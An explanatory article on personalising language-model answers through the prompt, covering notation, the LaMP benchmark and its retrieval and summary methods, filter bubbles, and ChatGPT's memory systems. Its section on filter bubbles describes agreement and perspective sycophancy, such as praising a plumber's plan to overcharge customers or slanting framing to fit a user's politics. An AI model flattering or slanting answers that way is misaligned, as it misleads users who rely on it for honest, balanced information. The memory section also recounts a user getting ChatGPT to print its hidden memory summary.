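# Personalising AI-generated content through prompts: how it scales and what it risks

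## What it means to personalise a model through its prompt

Personalisation means fitting what a computer system shows or writes to the person using it. Search engines, online shops and news sites have long done this by choosing which items each visitor sees. With a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the company that runs it can instead add information about the user to the prompt, the text the model receives. The model then fits its answer to that information, but the model itself stays the same for everyone. This method, called prompt-based personalisation, has spread with memory, a product feature that stores information from past conversations and puts some of it into later ones. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have such a feature, according to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026).

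### From prompt to answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to calculate which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers set the weights by training the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an overview of the field for policymakers, describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. Any further training that changes the weights is called fine-tuning. The weights do not change when the model answers a question.

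The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. The model then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned" and could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Because several continuations are plausible, the choice involves some randomness, and the same question can produce different answers. A difference between two people's answers is therefore not evidence of personalisation on its own.

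The user's question may be a small part of the prompt. ChatGPT combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and other software, and this software assembles the prompt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists possible sources of the text, including OpenAI itself, the application's developer, the user, the model's earlier replies and tools such as a web browser. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a revision of the document in August 2026.) The messages from OpenAI and the developer are together commonly called the system prompt, and users may not know they exist. In very long conversations, ChatGPT also drops part of the history, and the user may not know which part the model still has.

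Some of this hidden text is public. Anthropic starts every conversation in its Claude apps with a system prompt, and its *System prompts* page gives one version for each current model, the one used in some chats with web search turned off. Simon Willison, a programmer who compares these documents from release to release, pointed out in April 2026 that they omit the descriptions of tools that the model also receives. Outsiders can therefore read much of the prompt but seldom all of it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. That promise doesn't cover unintended slant that arises from what the software has stored about a user.

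### The definition, and two people with one question

Suppose a city is considering a daily charge for driving into its centre, and two residents each ask a chatbot, "What would the charge do to the city?" Ruth lives in the centre, cycles to work and belongs to an environmental group. Colin is a self-employed plumber who drives a van in from the suburbs and thinks taxes are already too high. The software stores a user profile for each of them, a short text with roughly these facts, and puts it in the prompt before the question.

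Write π for the model with its weights fixed, *x* for the request, *c*(*u*) for the text about user *u* that the software adds, and *y* for the answer. Prompt-based personalisation then means that

*y* ∼ π(*y* | *x*, *c*(*u*))

or in words, the model draws the answer from a set of probabilities that depend on the request and on the user's context. Ruth and Colin share π and *x*, and the operator's standing instructions are the same for both. Only *c*(*u*) differs. Because the model produces one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

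π(*y* | *x*, *c*(*u*)) = π(*y*₁ | *x*, *c*(*u*)) × π(*y*₂ | *x*, *c*(*u*), *y*₁) × π(*y*₃ | *x*, *c*(*u*), *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The term *c*(*u*) appears in every factor, so a single line about Colin's van can change the probability of every word that follows, including words unrelated to vans.

The notation is adapted from *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which separates the data a company holds about a user from the part that reaches the model. The data, *C*ᵤ, may include attributes such as age and occupation, past conversations, things the person has written, and ratings or other traces of behaviour. A function φ turns this data into the part that reaches the model, *c*(*u*) = φ(*C*ᵤ). It may write a summary or perform retrieval, which means selecting the stored items most relevant to the request. The data can also come from outside the chat.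 *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's whole web search history and the Meta AI app on activity on Facebook and Instagram. The model never receives what φ leaves out. If the summary of Colin keeps his opinion of taxes but omits his daughter's asthma, the model cannot connect the charge with her.

At best, personalisation makes the answer more useful. Colin's might explain how such schemes treat commercial vehicles, and Ruth's might deal with traffic on residential streets. This takes no extra training of the model, and if Colin deletes his profile, his next conversation starts without it.

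### Personalising by training

Liu and colleagues sort the methods of personalisation by where the user's information enters. Prompting works at the level of the input. Their second level is the model itself, where developers train extra parameters. Usually these form an adapter, a small set of weights added to a fixed model. One adapter can serve all users, with some marker to tell the model whose request it is handling, or each user can have one, so that Colin's answer comes from πᵤ(*y* | *x*), a slightly different model from Ruth's. The third level is the training objective. Ordinary training rewards the answers that people in general prefer. Personalised alignment, as researchers call it, gives each user a reward of their own, typically a weighted sum:

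*r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁(*u*) *r*₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂(*u*) *r*₂(*x*, *y*) + …

Each *r* is a score for one quality of an answer, such as brevity or technical depth, and its weight *w* is how much this user cares about that quality. Developers can train a model on the combined reward, or train one model per quality and blend them when the user sends a prompt. The levels overlap in practice, since training on a personal objective also changes the model's weights.

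Both kinds of training have trouble with ordinary users, who leave little data. An adapter trained on a few noisy examples can fit them too closely and do badly on anything new, and when the company replaces the underlying model, it may have to retrain every adapter. The reward methods mostly handle a few qualities, often three, that researchers chose beforehand, whereas real users have a history but no list of how much each quality matters to them. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues conclude in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) that training suits cases with plenty of data and enough benefit to justify the expense.

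Prompting has its own weaknesses. A summary loses detail, and retrieval may fetch the wrong records. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that prompts can steer the surface of an answer but struggle to change the reasoning behind it. The paper proposes using the prompt for immediate context and training for a person's stable preferences. How far the objection holds needs testing, and it may well apply less to tone, which a sentence in the prompt changes easily, than to judgement.

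### One system for each domain

Prompting also replaces an older arrangement in which every business trained its own recommender. A common design, collaborative filtering, starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A news site fills the cells with clicks, a shop with purchases, and an advertising network with responses to adverts. Most cells are empty, and the trained model predicts their values from the rows of users with similar records. Another design compares an item's features with those of items the user chose before. Google brought this sort of personalisation to web search in 2004 and extended it to all users, signed in or not, in December 2009.

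Such a system learns about only one domain. The numbers that predict which shoes Ruth will buy apply only to that shop's shoes, so her newspaper can't use them. Stock and tastes change, so the operator has to keep retraining the system. A new customer has an empty row and gets generic suggestions until the system has recorded enough of their behaviour, which engineers call the cold-start problem. A firm that also wanted tailored text, such as product descriptions or advertising copy, needed another model to write it. Research was similarly divided. Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Personalization of Large Language Models* that most studies dealt with either generating personalised text or applications such as recommendation, and seldom with both.

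With a general model, one profile can precede a question about news, shoes or the driving charge. The cold-start problem is milder, because Colin can describe his work in a sentence on his first day, but retrieval still has nothing to select from when a user has no history, a limit that Ziems and colleagues also point out. The drawback of using one profile for every topic is that a profile mentioning Ruth's environmental group is sent with her question about shoes unless the software withholds it, whereas a shop's recommender never had access to her politics.

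### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and sycophancy

The worry that personalisation narrows what people see is older than chatbots. In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, the activist Eli Pariser feared that search engines and social media feeds would show people more of what they like and hide the rest, leaving each person with different information and little common ground. His term "filter bubble" means a narrowed view of the world produced by a system that selects information to fit the user. Ruth is in a filter bubble if her news feed learns from her clicks and, without her choosing it, stops showing her reports of shops that lost trade under similar charges.

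Suppose instead that Ruth skips those reports herself, or asks the chatbot only why charges succeed. That is selective exposure, people's own tendency to seek information that agrees with them. An echo chamber is a setting in which a person meets mostly views like their own, whether because of their feed, their habits, their friends or a combination of these. The term describes Ruth's whole situation, so a slanted feed doesn't put her in an echo chamber if, for example, her brother runs a shop in the centre and complains to her about the charge every Sunday.

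Jain and colleagues distinguish two forms of sycophancy in what a model writes. Agreement sycophancy is excessive affirmation or flattery that protects the user's good opinion of themselves. Say Colin tells the chatbot that he will pay the charge once a day, visit four customers and bill each of them the full amount without saying so, and asks whether that is reasonable. An answer that praised his business sense and didn't mention that he would collect the charge four times would be agreement sycophancy. A model can do this without a profile of the user. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) explain in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that training makes models prone to it, because the people who rate answers tend to reward those that echo their views.

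A model can show perspective sycophancy through framing alone, without endorsing anything. Ruth reads that the charge would give streets back to residents and clean the air, with a late sentence on costs for tradespeople. Colin reads about a new cost for people who have to drive to earn a living, with a late sentence on air quality. Every statement in both answers may be accurate. Jain and colleagues concede that deciding when such mirroring becomes excessive requires a value judgement. This makes perspective sycophancy hard to measure. Van rates are plainly relevant to Colin. Putting air quality last might also reflect what is relevant to him, or it might be the start of a slant. A single answer can show both kinds of sycophancy at once. Many answers with the same slant, over months, could amount to a filter bubble.

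How common filter bubbles were before language models is disputed. *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a 2022 review by Oxford's Reuters Institute, cites estimates that 6 to 8 per cent of the British public are in politically partisan online news echo chambers. In a seven-country survey that the review draws on, the United States was the only country where more than 10 per cent of people relied solely on partisan sources. Search engines and social media generally led people to slightly more varied news, the opposite of what Pariser predicted. The small minority whose news was one-sided had mostly chosen it themselves.

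*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered 129 studies published up to the end of 2023 and traced much of their disagreement to method. Studies that map who connects with whom on a platform, and find that similar people follow each other, tend to report echo chambers, while surveys and other studies of all the media a person uses tend not to. The second kind is better evidence on whether people are cut off from other views, since a person with a one-sided Twitter feed may still watch the BBC. It counts against the strong version of Pariser's claim, at least for news. But the research focuses heavily on the United States, and the systems it examined did something different from a chatbot.

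### Choosing text and writing it

A recommender can show only what somebody has already written. It can favour the charge in Ruth's feed by placing one article above another, but Colin can open the same article and read the same words. The supply of articles also limits how closely the feed can fit her. A language model writes a new text for each reader. It can give Ruth and Colin the same figures in a different order, with different names for the charge and different omissions. This also makes slant harder to detect. An auditor can compare two lists of links line by line, but two generated answers would differ somewhat even without profiles, so the auditor needs many of them to tell a slant from chance.

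In 2024, when most chatbots still gave everyone the same kind of answer and OpenAI was only testing memory, Summerfield and colleagues raised the possibility that personalised models might flatter users' preconceptions or keep opposing views from them. They were unsure that this would deepen political division, partly because of the doubts about filter bubbles, and they thought a model tuned for balance might show people a wider range of opinion than social media had. They also reviewed three experiments on whether political messages from a language model change attitudes more when tailored to the reader, and none found a significant difference. Those results are reassuring about campaigns that try to win people over, but they have little bearing on Ruth and Colin, whose tailored answers would mostly leave their views unchanged.

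## Putting a user's own writing into the prompt: the LaMP tests

The profiles of Ruth and Colin are short descriptions, but a prompt can also contain examples of a person's writing. Much of the research on this method uses LaMP (Language Model Personalization), a benchmark, or standard set of tests, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google. For *LaMP*, Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023) collected records of what real people had written, rated or labelled. They held back some items and tested whether a model could reproduce them using the rest. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) still describes LaMP as the standard test of personalisation through prompts.

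### Seven tasks and a record for each person

| Task | What the model must produce | What the record contains | Average number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Which of two papers an author cited | The author's papers | 91 |
| Film tags | The tag a user gave a film, out of 15 | Film descriptions with the user's tags | 159 |
| Product ratings | The number of stars that went with a review | Amazon reviews with their stars | 188 |
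| News headlines | A journalist's headline for an article | Articles with their headlines | 287 |
| Scholarly titles | An author's title for an abstract | Abstracts with their titles | 90 |
| Email subjects | The sender's subject line for an email | Emails with their subject lines | 81 |
| Tweets | A user's own wording of a paraphrased tweet | The user's other tweets | 18 |

In symbols, the record of user *u* is

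*P*ᵤ = {(*x*₁, *y*₁), (*x*₂, *y*₂), …, (*x*ₘ, *y*ₘ)}

where each *x* is something the person responded to, such as a film, and *y* is the response, such as a tag. Salemi and colleagues call this collection a user profile, although it consists of raw examples and doesn't describe anybody. The datasets give no ages, political views or other demographic details. Each task has two versions. One tests the model on people whose data played no part in training, as if they were new users. The other gives the model a person's older items and asks it to predict newer ones. The emails come from a collection with restricted access, so later studies usually leave that task out.

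For citations and film tags, the score is the percentage of correct answers, and for product ratings it is the average error. For the writing tasks it is ROUGE, which measures how many words or sequences of words the output shares with what the person wrote. A model therefore scores well by matching what the person did, whether or not the result would be useful to them.

### How the software chooses and inserts examples

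A record of 287 news articles was far too long for the models of 2023, and long prompts still cost more to process. LaMP's method therefore uses retrieval, in five steps:

1. The software turns the request into a search query. In LaMP the query is simply the task's input, such as the article that needs a headline.
2. It scores every item in the record against the query. One option is BM25, an old formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. Another is Contriever, a neural network that converts each text into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
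3. It keeps the *k* items with the highest scores.
4. It inserts them into the prompt through a fixed template. For news, each example states that a certain headline is the title of a certain article, and the request for a new headline follows.
5. The model generates its answer.

Steps 1 to 4 fit in one formula, in which *Q* makes the query, *R* retrieves the items and *T* fills in the template:

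prompt = *T*(*x*, *R*(*Q*(*x*), *P*ᵤ, *k*))

The inserted text changes with each request *x*, whereas a written profile stays the same until someone edits it. A common score for comparing vectors is cosine similarity, *q*·*h* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*h*‖), where *q* is the query and *h* is the stored item. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* uses this score with *k* = 3 and adds a router, a step that determines from the request alone whether to search the record.

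In the 2023 experiments, a prompt could hold 512 tokens. Salemi and colleagues reserved 256 for the task and divided the rest equally among the examples. With four examples, each got 64 tokens, or about 48 words. When an article was too long, the software cut its text and kept the headline.

### The gains in 2023 and since

Salemi and colleagues tested two large models, GPT-3.5 and Google's open FlanT5-XXL, which has 11 billion weights, without training them on the tasks. Retrieved examples improved the scores by 12.2 per cent on average. With the examples, GPT-3.5 chose the right citation 69.5 per cent of the time, up from 54.1 per cent (guessing would give 50), and the right film tag 50.8 per cent of the time, up from 40.8. On tweets, both models did slightly worse with the examples. A much smaller model that the team fine-tuned on the tasks gained 23.5 per cent on average. All users shared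 that model's weights, and only the prompt differed from person to person.

Some of this gain had little to do with the individual. In one control, the team inserted a random item from anybody's record. For email subjects, this raised the fine-tuned model's ROUGE score from 0.379 to 0.473, compared with 0.486 for a random email by the right person and 0.586 for the best match from that person's record. A stranger's email therefore produced nearly half of the improvement, perhaps because it showed the model what a subject line in this collection looks like. Citations depended more on the person. Accuracy rose from 51.8 per cent to 53.9 with a stranger's paper, 59.8 with a random paper by the author and 68.8 with the best match.

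The benchmark has changed since then. Film tagging replaced sorting news articles into categories as the task called "LaMP-2", so early and late scores for it aren't comparable. A successor, LongLaMP, asks for longer texts such as whole abstracts and product reviews. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (2026) uses nine tasks from the two benchmarks. Another successor, *LaMP-QA*, tests full answers to users' questions, which is closer to what people do with a chatbot. Salemi and Zamani (2025) report that personal context improved results on it by 39 per cent in the best case.

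Newer models have not made the original tasks much easier. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran six of them with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. On the version that tests predictions of people's later choices, the model reached 64.5 per cent accuracy on citations when given five items retrieved by Contriever. Three years earlier, GPT-3.5 had scored 63.4 and the small fine-tuned model 71.4. The ROUGE score for headlines was 0.188, the same as FlanT5-XXL's in 2023. The two studies used different prompts and filters, so small gaps between them mean little, and a leading model of 2026 might do better. But moving from a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to one with 27 billion raised the accuracy of the established retrieval methods by only 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. This is probably because a person's past work only partly determines which paper they cite next, which limits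 even a capable model.

### Summaries, set questions and rewritten prompts

Retrieval gives the model a few items and leaves out the rest. Richardson, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models*, added a summary of the user's record. A language model writes the summary in advance, so it causes almost no delay when the user sends a request. For the citation task, they instructed the model to summarise the author's research interests, and for the headline task, to describe the journalist's style specifically enough to predict the next headline. The summary then goes into the prompt, alone or with retrieved items.

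Summaries helped most with citations. Four retrieved papers gave 70.9 per cent accuracy, a summary by GPT-3.5 without retrieval gave 73.8, and the summary with one paper gave 74.3. For headlines, four examples scored 0.188, better than the summary alone (0.170) or the summary with one example (0.181). For scholarly titles, the summary alone scored the same as no personal information. A summary seems to convey people's interests better than their writing style. Richardson and colleagues fine-tuned the small model that produced the final answers, but a summary can also go into the prompt of a model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

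Zhang (2024), in *Guided Profile Generation Improves Personalization with LLMs*, found that a model asked simply to describe a person may miss the features that matter for the task. When the task was to imitate someone's tweets, GPT-3.5 described the tweets' emotion and content but overlooked the person's habit of writing words in capitals. In guided profile generation, the model therefore first answers a set question about the raw record, such as whether capitals, emoji, abbreviations or punctuation are the most distinctive feature of the tweets. It then writes a profile based on its answer and uses that profile to carry out the task, usually with the raw record still in the prompt.

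In Zhang's main test, GPT-3.5 was given a list of someone's Amazon purchases and had to pick which of four products the same person had bought. Accuracy was 31.7 per cent without the list, 47.6 with it, 55.0 with an unguided profile and 65.1 with a guided one. The test design helped the guided profile, because the three wrong products came from categories in which the person had never bought anything, and the guiding question was which categories the purchases belonged to. Zhang acknowledges that a simple program comparing the meanings of product names did better still. On replies to Reddit discussions, the guided profile was no better than an unguided one. The method looks most useful when its designer knows in advance which feature of the record matters.

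FERMI, a method by Kim and Yang (2025), in *Few-shot Personalization of LLMs with Mis-aligned Responses*, searches for a good prompt by trial and error. It needs about 20 questions that the user has already answered. One model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, answers these questions using a candidate prompt *p*, and the software calculates a score:

*S*(*p*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *s*(*a*ᵢ, *â*ᵢ(*p*))

Here *a*ᵢ is the user's answer to question *i*, *â*ᵢ(*p*) is the model's, and *s* is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The software stores the five best prompts with their scores and information about the questions the model got wrong. GPT-4 uses this list to write four new prompts meant to do better. After ten rounds the user has a small set of personal prompts. When a new question arrives, the software picks the prompt that worked best on the three most similar old questions.

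On American survey questions, GPT-3.5 predicted 45.5 per cent of people's answers with no information about them and 49.8 per cent with three of their past answers. An older rewriting method, which gave GPT-4 the scores but not the failed cases, reached 50.2 per cent, and FERMI reached 54.6. The improvement on three LaMP tasks was smaller. The average error on product ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.34 stars, but ordinary retrieval alone cut it to 0.36. When the search used half of the past answers, it cost around a third of a dollar per user. Kim and Yang later got almost the same accuracy when they replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o-mini, which cost about a hundredth as much per token.

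A second survey test gave higher figures, 62.8 per cent without user information and 74.8 with FERMI, but its 46 "users" were countries, each represented by its most common answer. FERMI's prompt for Bulgaria instructed the model to set personal biases aside and give the answer that most Bulgarians would agree with. That suits the test but would work poorly for a Bulgarian who disagrees with the majority. Using FERMI in a chatbot also raises a wider problem, because its score measures how well a model predicts the user's opinions. Ruth does not need a prediction of her own opinion when she asks what the driving charge would do to the city.

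### One prompt, built two ways

Suppose Colin uses a writing assistant that has access to 60 of his old text messages. He asks it to tell a customer, Mrs Ahmed, that her bill will include part of the driving charge. With retrieval and *k* = 3, the complete prompt might be:

> You help people write text messages. Below are some messages this user has sent. Write in the same style.
>
> To a customer, about parking: "Morning Mr Doyle. Parking outside yours is £6 so that'll be on the bill. Any problem give me a ring. Colin"
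>
> To a customer, about a part: "Morning Mrs Reid. New valve came to £38, that'll be on the bill. Got the receipt if you want it. Colin"
>
> To a workmate, about a phone charger: "charger in the vans had it, bring yours"
>
> Write a text to Mrs Ahmed. Tuesday's bill will include £3 towards the driving charge.

With a summary, it might be:

> You help people write text messages. Write in the style of the user described below.
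>
> Colin is a self-employed plumber. His messages to customers are short, polite and informal. He opens with "Morning" and the customer's surname, gives the cost and the reason for it, and signs with his first name. He passes on extra costs such as parking and parts.
>
> Write a text telling Mrs Ahmed that Tuesday's bill will include £3 towards the driving charge.

The examples preserve Colin's wording, including "that'll be on the bill" and the offer at the end. But the model has to infer his habits from them, and one of the three, about a phone charger, is useless. The software picked it because "charger" looks like "charge". The summary covers all 60 messages and leaves out the charger, but it also omits most of Colin's phrases.

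Both prompts also leave out a message in which Colin told a retired customer that he never bills pensioners for parking. This matters because Mrs Ahmed is retired too. The message came fourth in the search, so a prompt with four examples would have included it. The summary omitted it because it was one message among 60.

### Thin records, stray items and long prompts

LaMP provides little evidence about people with short records. Its citation task includes only authors with at least 50 papers, and its rating task only customers with at least 100 reviews. Richardson and colleagues suggest that a new user's summary could draw on data from other applications. The conversation can also help. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that profiles and conversations contain some of the same information, and that a profile helps most when the right answer depends on the user and the conversation has not yet revealed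 enough about them.

When the record is long, irrelevant items reduce accuracy. In the test with countries, Kim and Yang inserted past answers directly into the prompt. Accuracy was 61.2 per cent with the three most relevant answers, 56.3 per cent with all 20 and 45.8 per cent with the three least relevant. GPT-3.5 did better without any user information, at 62.8 per cent. When GPT-4 rewrote the 20 answers as ordinary instructions, accuracy rose to 66.4 per cent, so the list format was partly responsible for the lower scores.

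*Less Is Personal* reports a similar pattern on LaMP. Average quality was highest with five items and fell slightly with ten. The share of answers that were worse than with no personal information rose from 13.2 per cent with one item to 23.2 with five and 31.7 with ten, so nearly a quarter of answers were worse even when the average was at its best. The paper proposes a small trained program that adds one item at a time, stops when another would not justify the added length, and may add none. The language model itself is unchanged, but its accuracy on citations rose from 64.5 to 68.6 per cent.

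The position of personal information in the prompt also matters. On LaMP tasks, *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization* (2024) found that items near the start of the prompt had more influence than later ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used much longer prompts to measure how often models agreed with users when they should not have. A matching profile directly before the question raised that rate by about 7 percentage points, but the rise was smaller when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the two. These findings are compatible because the order of the examples is separate from their distance from the question. If distance weakens a profile's influence in general, a long chat would also weaken the influence of instructions that the user wanted the model to follow.

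Standard scores may not reveal that a summary has left out exceptions. For the old news task, Richardson and colleagues' summary gave only the category that a journalist wrote in most often. Combined with one retrieved article, it still raised accuracy from 78.2 to 81.4 per cent. Most of a journalist's articles belong to the usual categories, so a summary that ignores the occasional piece on another subject can do well on average. Leaving out an exception like Colin's rule about pensioners would also have little effect on the average score.

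### Measuring which words depend on the user

None of these scores identifies the parts of an answer that the personal information has changed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level*, describe a way to find them, called PerContrast. It takes a finished answer and calculates the probability of each token twice, once with the user's information in the prompt and once without it. In the notation used for Ruth and Colin, the result for token *y*ᵢ is

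PIR(*y*ᵢ) = log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *c*(*u*), *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁) − log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

PIR stands for Personal Influence Ratio. Suppose the text to Mrs Ahmed begins with "Morning", which has a probability of 40 per cent with Colin's messages in the prompt and 2 per cent without them. The word is 20 times as likely with the messages, so its PIR is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. A word that is equally likely either way has a PIR of 0. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the PIRs of its tokens add up to the logarithm of how many times as likely the whole answer is with the personal information.

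Zhang and colleagues developed the measure for training, but calculating it requires no training. To check it, they had GPT-4o write questions and short answers for 100 invented people and mark the words that reflected each person. Human annotators verified the marks, which covered about 200 of some 800 tokens. PerContrast treated a token as personal if its PIR was above 1, meaning the user's information made it at least 2.7 times as likely. It found the marked words more accurately than a model asked to pick them out. Searching for words that appeared in both the description and the answer found only 26.5 per cent of them. For example, if someone who prefers headsets to earbuds says they like "the ones that cover my ears", that search would miss it. The researchers deliberately made the personal words stand out in this dataset, so such words would be harder to find in ordinary answers.

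A high PIR shows that a word depends on the information in the prompt, but another person's information might have had the same effect. *Less Is Personal* tests for this by replacing the user's records with other people's. It averages the same difference in log-probability over the tokens of the user's real answer. The user's own items made each token about 4 per cent more likely on average. Closely matched items from other people gave an increase of about 2.4 per cent, and another user's whole selection gave 0.5 per cent. As with the email subjects in 2023, part of the benefit came from having a suitable example, whoever wrote it.

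PerContrast can also underestimate a profile's influence, because both calculations include the earlier words of the answer. Once Colin's phrase "that'll be on the" has appeared, "bill" is likely even without his messages, so it gets a low PIR. The measure also doesn't separate useful tailoring from slant. In an answer about the driving charge, a sentence on van rates and a sentence that plays down air quality could have equally high values. If Colin's profile led the model to leave out air quality, there would be no words to measure. An auditor could look for such omissions by running the comparison on an answer written without the profile and checking which of its words the profile makes less likely.

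## A profile the system writes itself: ChatGPT's memory

LaMP used existing records, such as an author's papers or a journalist's headlines. A chatbot has only its conversations, so the user or the software has to choose which details to keep. At first, ChatGPT and its users shared this task through a list of notes, which OpenAI launched in April 2024. A year later, OpenAI added a profile that the software wrote by itself, and in June 2026 it made a new version of that profile the main system.

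### Saved memories, from 2024

The first version kept a list of short notes about each user. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish. When she later wants a birthday card for the child, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. The model wrote these notes during the conversation by calling a tool named "bio", and the software added them to the prompts of later chats.

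OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of the 2026 system, says the old system relied on strong cues to save a memory, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In 2024, however, OpenAI told users they could also let ChatGPT pick up details itself.

From September 2024, ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" when it saved a note, with a link that let users easily inspect the whole list. Users could delete one note or all of them, tell ChatGPT to forget something, switch memory off, or open a temporary chat that neither used memory nor added to it. OpenAI stored the notes separately from the chats, so deleting a conversation did not delete the notes saved from it.

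Notes also stayed on the list after they stopped being true. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes an example from OpenAI in which one note records that the user is training for a marathon and another records that the user has sprained an ankle. The model received both notes unless the user removed the outdated one.

### A hidden summary, from 2025

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's past chats. A background process read them and wrote a profile of the user without needing a cue. The company now calls this the first version of "dreaming". ChatGPT also kept using the list of notes.

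An investigation by Johann Rehberger suggested that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of past conversations and inserted it into the prompt at the start of every new chat. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, had first guessed that it used retrieval to search old chats for each request. He got ChatGPT to print his own summary by asking for the text under its headings. It recorded that he lived in Half Moon Bay, California, was especially fond of pelicans and often checked facts against other sources. It also included his phone model, his average message length and a rating of his recent messages, a quarter of which counted as "good interaction quality".

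He had discovered the feature by accident when he uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The resulting picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay". He also had to repeat an experiment on whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, because ChatGPT already had information about where he lived.

Users had less control over this summary than over the list. They could ask ChatGPT what it remembered, but they had no page where they could read the summary or delete a line. They could switch off the use of chat history, and Willison concluded that archiving a conversation would keep it out of the summary. In August 2025 OpenAI added a setting he had asked for, which confines memory to a single project. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* advises people to use the list for anything they always want ChatGPT to know,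 because details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates them.

Whether users were asked for consent depended on where they lived. When a lighter version reached free accounts in June 2025, users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland saw a prompt before the feature started, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025). Elsewhere, it turned on automatically for anyone who already had memory enabled.

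### Dreaming, from June 2026

The current system, which OpenAI introduced to paying users in the United States on 4 June 2026, uses background synthesis as its main form of memory. Some accounts can still use the old list. According to OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the synthesis can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected applications such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region.

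Users can now read a memory summary, written in prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. They can type a correction, or highlight a passage and change it. But the summary is only a high-level view of what ChatGPT may use, so *c*(*u*), in the earlier notation, can contain details about Colin that the summary leaves out.

OpenAI doesn't publish the text that enters the prompt, but it says ChatGPT looks for stored context only when this is likely to improve an answer, so the new system selects information for each request. ChatGPT can also use memory to write its web searches, for instance by adding the user's location or diet to a search for restaurants, so the profile can also affect the answer through the search results. If Colin asked about the driving charge and the search included his trade, the model might receive mostly pages about vans and tradespeople.

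OpenAI illustrates the change with a user who mentions a trip to Singapore and later, back home in California, asks for takeaway food still available that night. With an outdated memory, ChatGPT calculates that it is 5.19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends 24-hour places there, beginning with McDonald's delivery. With dreaming, the software changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, and ChatGPT suggests restaurants near the user's home in Portola Valley.

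The request *x* is the same in both cases, and the user hasn't mentioned coming home. The answer changes because φ, the function that turns stored data into *c*(*u*), now accounts for the date. The revision assumes that the trip took place. If the user had cancelled it without telling ChatGPT, the profile could contain a false statement that the user never made.

### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI judges memory by three criteria. The first is whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, such as the camera someone owns when they ask which flash to buy. The second is whether it follows preferences and constraints, for example by suggesting meatless meals to a vegetarian. The third is whether it stays current.

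The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports the scores from OpenAI's charts. Success at recalling facts rose from 41.5 per cent with the 2024 system to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 per cent, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent. The new system still failed about one test in six on recall, one in four on staying current and more than one in four on preferences. The scores are for paid accounts, and OpenAI doesn't report how many questions it used or how it chose them.

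Memory of this kind needs no training for each user, but it takes computing power because a model has to process every person's conversations in the background. OpenAI cut the computing needed to provide dreaming to free users to roughly a fifth. It says this reduction made the feature practical for free accounts and allowed more memory for paying ones. It doesn't give the cost in money or the energy used, either before or after the reduction.

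All three criteria reward the model for using what it has stored. As OpenAI describes them, they don't check for personal details appearing where they aren't wanted, like the sign in Willison's picture. They also don't test whether a profile slants political answers, makes the model agree too readily or causes it to leave useful options out of its advice.

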